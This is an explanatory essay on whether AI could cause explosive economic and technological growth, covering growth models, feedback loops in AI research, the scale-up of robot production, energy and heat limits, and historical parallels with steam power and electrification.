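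The prospects look better for software. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that AI researchers would set off accelerating progress in AI software at roughly even. They cite a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho as evidence that doubling the research effort generally more than doubles a program's performance or efficiency, which means that m + f is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the same survey as evidence that software progress doesn't accelerate without AI or some other additional loop. Both results can be true. If m is 0.75 and f is 0.5, progress slows down with a fixed research force but speeds up when the research force improves along with the software.

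### When output buys the researchers

A growing economy would not leave its stock of computers fixed. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2017 when automation would make economic growth accelerate or even explode. A simplified version of the reasoning starts with output, Y:

Y = A Kᵃ

K is the stock of machines, including computers, and a is the share of production that machines account for. People do the rest, and their number stays the same. If the economy keeps investing the same share of its output, machines and output end up growing at the same rate, which is 1/(1 − a) times the growth rate of technology. Research labour depends on how many computers there are and on how much each can do, so its growth rate is the sum of the two. Growth therefore accelerates if:

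m × [1 + 1/(1 − a)] > 1 − f

Capital earns around a quarter of all income, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. If *a* is a quarter, research labour grows 2.3 times as fast as technology. By Bloom's estimates, it would have to grow 3.1 or 3.2 times as fast to keep growth steady, so growth would still slow down. Growth would accelerate if *a* rose above about 0.55. If machines did everything, *a* would be 1, and growth would accelerate no matter how steeply ideas got harder to find.

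Reinvestment matters even if nobody invents anything. In Davidson's example, handing out more and more laptops makes people more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use them. An AI system that replaces both the laptop and its user removes that limit, because each additional machine adds as much as the last.

A 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek extends the analysis to networks of technologies in which improving one speeds up progress in others. Suppose that making software 1% better speeds up software progress by 0.5% and chip progress by 0.6%, and that making chips 1% better speeds up chip progress by 0.5% and software progress by 0.6%. Neither technology's effect on itself is strong enough to sustain acceleration. But if both improve by 1%, each progresses 1.1% faster, which is enough. Estimates for a single industry can therefore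 miss an acceleration that depends on several industries together.

### Davidson's forecast and its critics

Davidson concluded that the chance of explosive growth by 2100 was above 10%. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would produce explosive growth at more than one-third, then multiplied the two. The 10% figure is a lower limit, and his own estimate for explosive growth by 2100 was about 30%.

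One objection he considered is that growth of 30% a year is far higher than any on record. He replied that the same was once true of the growth rates of 1400 and 1900, so anyone who reasoned this way in the past would have been wrong repeatedly. This is a good reply to people who rule out 30% growth altogether, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

A more damaging possibility is that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find, not because families got smaller. Replacing the missing people with computers might then achieve little. Davidson found in several growth models that growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century if more output had still led to more people, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as they did, though he admits the models could be wrong about this. In the calculation above, Bloom's estimate is easily enough to prevent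 acceleration if the stock of computers is fixed instead of growing through reinvestment.

Davidson also considered things that could slow an economy full of capable AI, such as regulation, slow experiments, the transport of materials and the time people need to adjust. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that one of them would keep growth below 30% a year, but said he had spent very little time on the question. As evidence that such growth is possible, he pointed out that some businesses grow that fast and that large economies have grown by 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. The comparison with businesses is weak because a growing firm can hire staff and buy equipment from the rest of the economy, which the world economy as a whole cannot do.

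### Tasks that resist automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones also describe how automation could spread very widely without causing explosive growth. Suppose a research project takes ten days, and computers learn to do nine days' worth of the work instantly. The project now takes one day. Better computers can't shorten it further if people still have to do that last day's work. Growth rises while the automation is happening, then falls back. It stays high only if people keep automating more tasks, or automate all of them.

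Davidson replies that firms might eventually automate every essential task or reorganise their work to avoid the rest. He accepts that people may keep doing some tasks because customers want a person to do them, as in some kinds of care. The objection is stronger against growth that keeps accelerating than against a large temporary rise, since a tenfold improvement spread over twenty years would still add about 12% a year.

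In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist Nordhaus looked for signs of the same problem in American statistics. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet productivity growth had not taken off. Nordhaus argued that this was because information is a limited substitute for other things. People still need food, and factories need labour, energy and materials as well as computers.

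Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. Suppose people spend half their money on information and half on other things, and the price of information halves. With an elasticity of 2, they buy so much more information that its share of spending rises to two-thirds. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only a little more, and its share falls to 41%. In the second case, information matters less to the economy as it keeps getting cheaper, and growth ends up depending on whatever improves slowly.

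Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012. Spending generally grew least in the categories whose prices fell most, which implies an elasticity below 1. Unlimited growth in his model also requires information to replace other inputs in production, so even a high elasticity among consumers would not be enough.

Nordhaus proposed seven tests, using statistics such as wages, productivity and capital's share of income. According to Davidson, five of them suggest that the United States was not moving towards explosive growth. The other two suggest that it was, but slowly enough that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100 if the trends continued. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040, but it barely changed his view of the second half of the century.

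That seems about right, because the data end by 2014 and show how well the computers of the time could replace workers. A spreadsheet replaces some of an accountant's work, but a machine that can do everything an accountant does would raise the elasticity. The tests are more useful as a continuing check on whether this has started, since capital's share of income should rise if AI were replacing labour throughout the economy.

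### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems collectively match human researchers. In 2025 they thought AI would likely reach that point within two decades.

Their argument uses the formula for human researchers, m n ÷ (1 − f), with a far larger n, so it doesn't require m + f to be above 1. By their estimates, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year.

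They then calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. With m at three-quarters, making progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as much research effort. At that pace, ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so research effort must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its normal rate. Over ten years, the total increase is about 620-fold. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human effort, a total increase of about ten-million-fold. By their equation, that would produce more than 300 years of progress.

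They describe AI research effort as growing 600 times as fast as human effort. This compares annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%, which exaggerates the gap. AI effort doubles about 80 times as often as human effort.

Thinking is only part of research. A drug trial takes time to show side effects, and a laboratory with ten benches can't use a million new chemists. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if equipment and physical work did not increase, making progress ten times as fast would require another 3.7 times as much thinking. To be safe, they raise their requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their cautious scenario. They also argue that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. With so much thinking available, they add, scientists could design each experiment much better.

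Bloom's estimates come from a period when American research effort grew 23-fold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to a ten-million-fold increase. In a footnote, they try an alternative equation in which each doubling of research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Progress then becomes only about thirteen times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". Past data can't show which equation would hold over such a range, but under either one, a vast number of capable AI researchers would speed up technology considerably.

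### How long each turn of the loop takes

All of these equations assume that a better AI system speeds up research immediately, but somebody has to design, train and install the next system first. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. It may be seconds when an AI system rewrites its own instructions, months when a company trains a new model, and decades when the improvement requires a new way of making chips.

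Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes six months to build. Capability then grows fourfold a year. If AI researchers cut the generation time to one month, capability grows about 4,000-fold a year. Growth accelerates while the generation time is falling, but if no one can build a new model in less than a month, the growth rate then stays at about 4,000-fold a year.

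Ord calls explosive growth singular if it has a finite-time singularity. That requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. He thinks every way of improving AI probably takes some minimum time, so an explosion that keeps getting faster without becoming singular is much more likely.

He expects such an explosion to have several phases. Progress starts at a human pace, speeds up as machines take over more of the work, continues for a while at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally levels off. This may happen well before AI reaches the limits of possible intelligence, for instance because training data run short or because better chips need a manufacturing method that doesn't exist yet.

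Ord's argument makes a literal singularity less likely, but change could still be very fast. A constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI research into each year without any singularity. The argument also makes an explosion harder to recognise. If monthly growth keeps rising by ten percentage points, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, it never reaches infinity, though the early figures may look hyperbolic. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth.

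### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

Tom Cunningham of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and his colleagues tried to measure the loop in AI development itself. They ask when progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

Their basic loop has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before. Progress is self-sustaining if the product of the three strengths is above 1.

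For the first link, they use estimates that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each been tripling every year, which gives a strength of 1. For the second, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The data imply a strength of about 6.5, so for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

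Nobody has measured this last effect well. Cunningham and colleagues base a rough estimate on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. Anthropic's staff said using Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when the benefits of AI for programmers were still doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

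Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. The staff's estimate is probably too high, which makes it more likely that the loops are still too weak. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold under other estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, with everything else kept the same.

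| Estimated improvement in algorithms per year | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 7% |

If the last estimate is right, 9% a point would already be enough. But the threshold may also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by its own AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be more than tripling each year. If so, each unit of effort achieves less. The estimate is too rough to show how close AI development is to the threshold, and the companies don't publish the spending figures that would improve it.

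Other measurements also suggest that AI is contributing more, but they disagree about how much. In a 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic also compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, and Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Yet Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reported no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI.

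These findings are more compatible than they may seem. If programmers finish their code four times as fast but still wait just as long for experiments to run, the whole project speeds up much less than fourfold. Experiments also use a great deal of computing power. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. Economists have studied whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but their results are inconclusive.

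Money could strengthen the loop, because as AI improves, companies earn more and can buy more chips and data. Their revenue has been roughly tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their 15% threshold, partly because they expect such effects to be slower, so a smaller gain might be enough in practice. For now, AI companies pay for most of their research with investors' money, so this part of the loop depends on investors expecting progress to continue.

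Forecasters asked in August 2025 thought a sharp acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) gave an 8% chance. Effective compute is the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for better algorithms. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast doesn't imply a sharp acceleration, because an AI system might build its successor without any human help and progress might still not accelerate if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

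An acceleration could also be brief, because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research on making fuller use of the chip can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements that are easy to test and progress then depends on those that are harder to test.

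They also think AI may become very good at improving algorithms, mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer, without improving nearly as fast at work that is harder to check. AI research could then accelerate while the rest of the economy grew at about its usual rate. For the old loop between output and ideas to return in full, AI would have to get better at producing food, houses and medical care as well as at producing AI.

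## Would energy and materials limit growth driven by AI?

If White and Wrigley were right to put energy at the centre of history, a change as large as the Industrial Revolution should increase both the energy people capture and the computing they do. In Morris's figures, energy capture in the leading Western economies rose sixfold between 1800 and 2000. AI has not yet caused a comparable increase.

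Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026). Use grew by 17% that year, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA had projected about 950 TWh for 2030, but its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts the figure at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

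The table compares these amounts with the world's electricity generation in 2025 and with humanity's total energy use. The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity that year, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. Humanity's total energy use is roughly 20 trillion watts, or 175,000 TWh a year.

| | 2025 (485 TWh) | 2030 projection (1,000 TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with world electricity in 2025 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
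| Compared with all energy people use now | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Kilocalories per day for each person alive now | 140 | 280 |

The present figure, 140 kilocalories, is about the food energy in two slices of bread. Data centres' share of total energy would be somewhat higher if it included the heat that power stations lose. A small share now is weak evidence against a large change later, since the first steam engines also burned only a little of Britain's coal. If data centres' energy use kept growing by 17% a year, by the early 2060s it would match all the energy humanity uses today.

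Sites built for AI are growing much faster. The IEA tracks 93 of them by satellite, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that their total estimated capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years.

### Factories that build factories

Energy use would rise much further if AI took over physical production. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this an industrial explosion and divide it into three phases. First AI systems direct human workers, then robots and automated factories build more robots and factories without human help, and finally machines make products with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

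In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimated how fast automated industry could copy itself. Binder started with US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others. Companion tables show the buildings and machines each industry owned. Steelmakers, for example, need electricity and furnaces, and furnace makers need steel. Binder replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest the whole system could grow.

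In the calculation, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The calculation assumes no new inventions, so the result doesn't depend on whether ideas get harder to find. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because there would be no workers for extra factories. An automated economy would double every 20 months if people reinvested half of its output.

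Robots could also pay for themselves quickly. If one costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night.

Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few capable robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, which means growth of about 19% a year, then 41%. The IEA expects electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). At that pace, demand would take about 19 years to double.

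Binder thinks that only oil would truly run short. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so he expects even large increases in its cost to matter little. But an input can be cheap and still be indispensable, as Ayres and Warr said of energy. The tables record what an average mine or power station needed in 2017, so they don't show how long it takes to open a new one.

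### Gears, power lines and permits

Denain and Rivière (2026) studied those delays for the research organisation Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if every reducer went into humanoids, current output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

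Companies can also expand only as fast as they can build factories. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. If demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years. Denain and Rivière's estimate is lower partly because they assume people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

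Wartime production shows that individual industries can grow faster than Binder's economy. American tank output rose about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War. But the government achieved this by converting car factories, and an economy expanding every industry at once has no idle industry to convert. The synthetic rubber industry, which started from almost nothing, took four years to build up even with government money and wartime urgency.

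Electricity supply may be the slowest part to expand. More than 2,500 gigawatts of power stations, storage and large users are waiting for grid connections, Infobae reports. Renewable power plants take one to five years to build, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware. Some companies generate power on site instead, but turbines are scarce. The IEA expects shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to last for years, and has lowered its projection of data-centre demand to account for them.

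These are limits on the speed of growth, because over time manufacturers can make more gears and grid operators can build more lines. Such delays could easily stretch a doubling time of one year to five, but that would still be far shorter than the world economy's present doubling time of more than twenty years.

Governments could slow growth further. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them. This is plausible over decades. But in the first few years, most chips and robot parts would come from a few suppliers, which governments could control more easily.

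### When might androids outnumber people?

Zaccone and colleagues asked how long it would take for the world to have more humanoid robots than people. They adapted an equation that Zaccone and Trachenko had applied to human population:

da/dt = (q + r a) × exp(K aᵞ)

Here a is the number of working humanoids in billions, q is production that doesn't depend on how many already exist, and r measures how production increases with their number. K is negative in the fit, so growth slows as the number rises, and γ sets how gradually it slows. The curve starts with 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and reaches a billion in 2050, when the number is still growing by about 10% a year. By 2100 there are about 4 billion humanoids and 10.2 billion people.

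The number of androids would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years to equal the number of people by 2050. Zaccone and colleagues present this as an extreme case, not a forecast.

Zaccone and colleagues' equation closely fits the curve, but the curve is built from an estimate and projections rather than observations. The starting figure is a rough estimate, the billion comes from a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley, and the points in between follow the shape of the bank's forecast for the United States. The researchers acknowledge all this.

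Zaccone and colleagues' more useful result concerns robots that help build robots. If a robot lasts ten years, about a tenth of all robots wear out each year, so robots could increase their numbers through their own production alone only if each contributed more than a tenth of a new robot a year. If robots start contributing in 2050 and ordinary factories continue as before, about 0.13 new robots per robot per year would be enough for robots to equal the number of humans by 2100. When the researchers varied their assumptions widely, the required rate was mostly between 0.1 and 0.34.

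Binder's yearly doubling implies making more than one new robot for every existing robot each year. At that pace, a billion robots would become ten billion in under four years. The date therefore depends mainly on a production rate that nobody can yet measure. Counting androids is also a poor way to measure industrial capacity, because it leaves out robotic arms and driverless diggers, which may do most of the work.

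The equation leaves out energy, as Zaccone and colleagues point out. If ten billion robots each drew an average of 500 watts, they would use 44,000 TWh a year, a third more electricity than the world generated in 2025. Supplying that would mean building a lot of generating capacity, but it is only a quarter of the energy humanity uses now.

### How hot would the Earth get?

Much larger increases in energy use would eventually overheat the planet. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal, uranium or fusion. Human energy use is now about one six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so the direct warming is only about a hundredth of a degree. Today's global warming comes instead from greenhouse gases, which trap heat from the Sun.

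The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. The surface averages about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If w is human heat divided by absorbed sunlight, a simple estimate of the new temperature is:

T = 288 × (1 + w)^¼

The table shows the warming this formula gives and how soon it would occur at three rates of growth in energy use. The fastest is Binder's yearly doubling.

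| Energy use compared with today | Human heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1% | 0.7 °C | 180 | 16 | 6 |
| 300 times | 5% | 3.5 °C | 250 | 22 | 8 |
| 6,000 times | 100% | 54 °C | 380 | 33 | 13 |
| 11,000 times | 180% | 85 °C (water boils) | 410 | 35 | 13 |

The last row agrees with Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, which says continued growth in energy use would boil water at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the warming in the first two rows could be two or three times as large as shown. Growth would have to stop long before water boiled, because heat alone would do serious damage somewhere between 60 and 300 times present energy use.

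Solar panels partly avoid the problem, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway, but they need land. Panels that covered a tenth of the world's land and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply very roughly 30 times today's energy use.

The Earth therefore has room for perhaps five to eight more doublings of energy use. The sixfold rise in Western energy capture since 1800 was fewer than three doublings. The limits set by heat and sunlight would leave room for an AI-driven expansion larger than the Industrial Revolution, but growth of 30% a year would reach them within about two decades, unless industry moved into space.

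### The Kardashev scale

Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by power shows how far such an expansion could go beyond the Earth. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as a planet can supply, Type II uses the output of a star, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned these types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

P is power in watts, and each tenfold increase adds 0.1 to the score. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and scores 0.73. The 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC would score about 0.29 if each captured 4,000 kilocalories a day, Morris's figure for Ice Age foragers. Type I begins at 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times present use. Humanity would reach it in about 270 years if power use grew 2.3% a year, or in 24 years if it grew 30% a year. If humanity produced all that power on Earth without using sunlight, the planet would warm by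 about 6 °C.

Type II begins at 10²⁶ watts, close to the Sun's output. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's output within 1,400 years and the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500. Nobody could reach most of those stars in 2,500 years, even at the speed of light.

### Could output grow without more energy?

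People can get more from the same energy, but only up to a point. A power station that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity could at most become two and a half times as efficient, which would allow 46 years of 2% growth. Scientific American concludes that economic growth can't continue indefinitely on a constant energy supply.

Growth could come from services such as software and music, which can become more valuable without using much more energy. If output grew by 2.3% a year for 300 years while energy use stayed the same, the economy would be about 900 times larger but would still depend on the same supply of energy for food, heating and transport. Energy would not get cheaper as other things did, so Nordhaus's findings suggest that it would take up a growing share of the economy and slow its growth.

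Karnofsky's broader argument covers every kind of output. If the world economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it becomes about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20.

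Some readers objected that people might keep creating more value from the same matter. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky replied with a thought experiment. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. An economy growing 2% a year would reach that much value in about 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better. Karnofsky accepts that this doesn't prove endless growth is impossible, but he sees no good reason to expect it from a trend only a couple of centuries old.

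He concludes that growth must eventually slow down, collapse, or speed up until it reaches its limits. This is a good reason not to treat today's growth rate as permanent. It is much weaker evidence that growth will accelerate this century, because 2% growth could continue for thousands of years before reaching the limit he calculates, or slow gradually without speeding up first.

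## What do earlier information and general-purpose technologies suggest about the pace of AI's effects?

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam didn't catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until about 1830. Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because each kept improving for decades and changed many industries. Steam and electricity both took a long time to raise growth noticeably. These delays are the main historical evidence that AI could be very capable for years before it changed the economy much, even if energy and materials were plentiful.

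### Eighty years of steam

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker. Its method, growth accounting, adds the effect of firms installing more steam power per worker to the effect of steam power getting cheaper.

Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker from engines in mines and mills grew by 3.9% a year, and income from these engines made up 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points to annual growth. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Across 9.7 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.8% of national output. Spread over forty years, this saving adds another 0.05 points a year.

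The table gives Crafts's results for all three uses of steam, in percentage points of growth per year.

| Period | Engines in mines and mills | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Over the seventy years to 1830, steam raised output per worker by only about 1% in total. Early engines used too much coal. Watt's needed 12.5 pounds to deliver one horsepower for an hour, down from 30 pounds for older engines, but this was still too much for most mills with a good stream nearby. High-pressure engines cut the figure to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, after engineers had learned to build boilers that could withstand the pressure. On long voyages, coal also took up cargo space, and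 even in 1870 steamships could not profitably travel much further than 3,500 miles.

Crafts's figures leave out indirect benefits, such as larger factories and more specialised trade. He thinks these came mostly after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier. Ayres and Warr's objection that a cheap input can be indispensable also applies to growth accounting. But before 1830 most mills could have used water power instead of steam, so the objection gives little support to the idea that steam drove early industrial growth.

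### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that factory output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

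Steam-powered factories had heavy overhead shafts that carried power to the machines through belts. When owners first bought electric motors, many used each one to turn a section of the old shafting, which drove a whole group of machines, so the factory's appearance and operation changed little. Later, engineers gave every machine its own motor. The building no longer had to support the shafts, so it could be light and single-storey, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Workers could also shut down one department without stopping the rest. Electricity also saved energy, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the gain in output from the same labour and equipment more important.

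Engineers had imagined much of this by 1900. Owners waited because their existing factories still made money and electricity from power stations became cheap only during the First World War. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright credit the productivity surge to these changes as well as to electricity.

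David and Wright's 5% can't be compared directly with Crafts's figures for steam, because Crafts isolated the direct effect of one technology on a whole economy, while David and Wright measured all productivity growth in one sector, whatever caused it. Productivity in the whole American private economy rose by about 22% over the 1920s, compared with 76% in manufacturing.

Newer technologies may raise productivity sooner. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Computers and telecommunications were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain, and about 1.8 points in the late 1990s. Only about 0.2 points of the difference comes from how American statisticians adjust for better computers. Fisher and Severini describe a law that the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed to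 generalise this kind of pattern. He argues that each technology eventually levels off, but that every new one rises more steeply than the last.

These delays depend a lot on the starting date. Counting from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine, gives steam a delay of nearly 140 years. David (1989), who made the comparison between electric dynamos and computers famous, warned that it has many limitations if taken literally.

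### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI's effects to be as profound as electricity's but to take decades. In slides of the same title, Narayanan separates the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt to them.

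Progress at one stage doesn't automatically speed up the next. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century although the harm from the delay is obvious. Better AI wouldn't by itself persuade governments to replace it. In some fields, faster work may produce little of value. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

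They also distinguish between making a product available and getting people to use it well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only about 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. But that figure is also a reason not to read too much into slow adoption. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and added a feature that picked a model automatically, without anyone having to learn anything or reorganise an office.

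Critics object to the word "normal". oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI may change the labour market slowly but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI systems gradually become able to replace people in most of their work, the result will be extraordinary even if it takes decades. The disagreement is partly about the label. Narayanan and Kapoor say they use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that AI is mundane or predictable. But the disagreement also matters for forecasts, because forecasters couldn't infer the size of the eventual change from a slow start.

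### Could AI do the work of adoption?

Unlike an electric motor, an AI system as capable as a good engineer could help a company adopt it by drawing up plans for a better factory, rewriting the company's software and training its staff. If so, adoption would speed up as AI improved, and the delays in adopting steam and electricity would be a poor guide to the pace of AI's effects.

The history of steam power suggests that AI's ability to do research could make a large difference to how soon its effects arrive. Steam's effects were delayed mainly by slow progress in engineering and science. Physicists explained only around 1850 why high pressure saved so much fuel, and a large supply of capable artificial researchers might have worked it out much sooner. Joel Mokyr, whose theory makes growth depend on understanding why techniques work, is optimistic about AI for a similar reason. He has long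 argued that science leaps ahead when it gets better instruments, as astronomy did with the telescope, and he sees computers and AI as such instruments. He also thinks predictions that machines would leave most workers without jobs have been wrong since the Industrial Revolution, though displaced workers often suffered badly.

The history of electricity suggests that AI's intelligence could make little difference to how fast it is adopted. Engineers already had the main ideas for a better factory in 1900, but the cost of abandoning buildings that still worked held owners back. More intelligence wouldn't have made those buildings wear out faster. AI may face less of this problem in offices, where a firm can replace software without replacing the building. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Hospitals, power grids and courts have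 much more to rebuild, and they must follow rules that engineers can't change.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. They expect that most of the obstacles to building and using powerful systems will be outside the systems, so better technical design won't remove them. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

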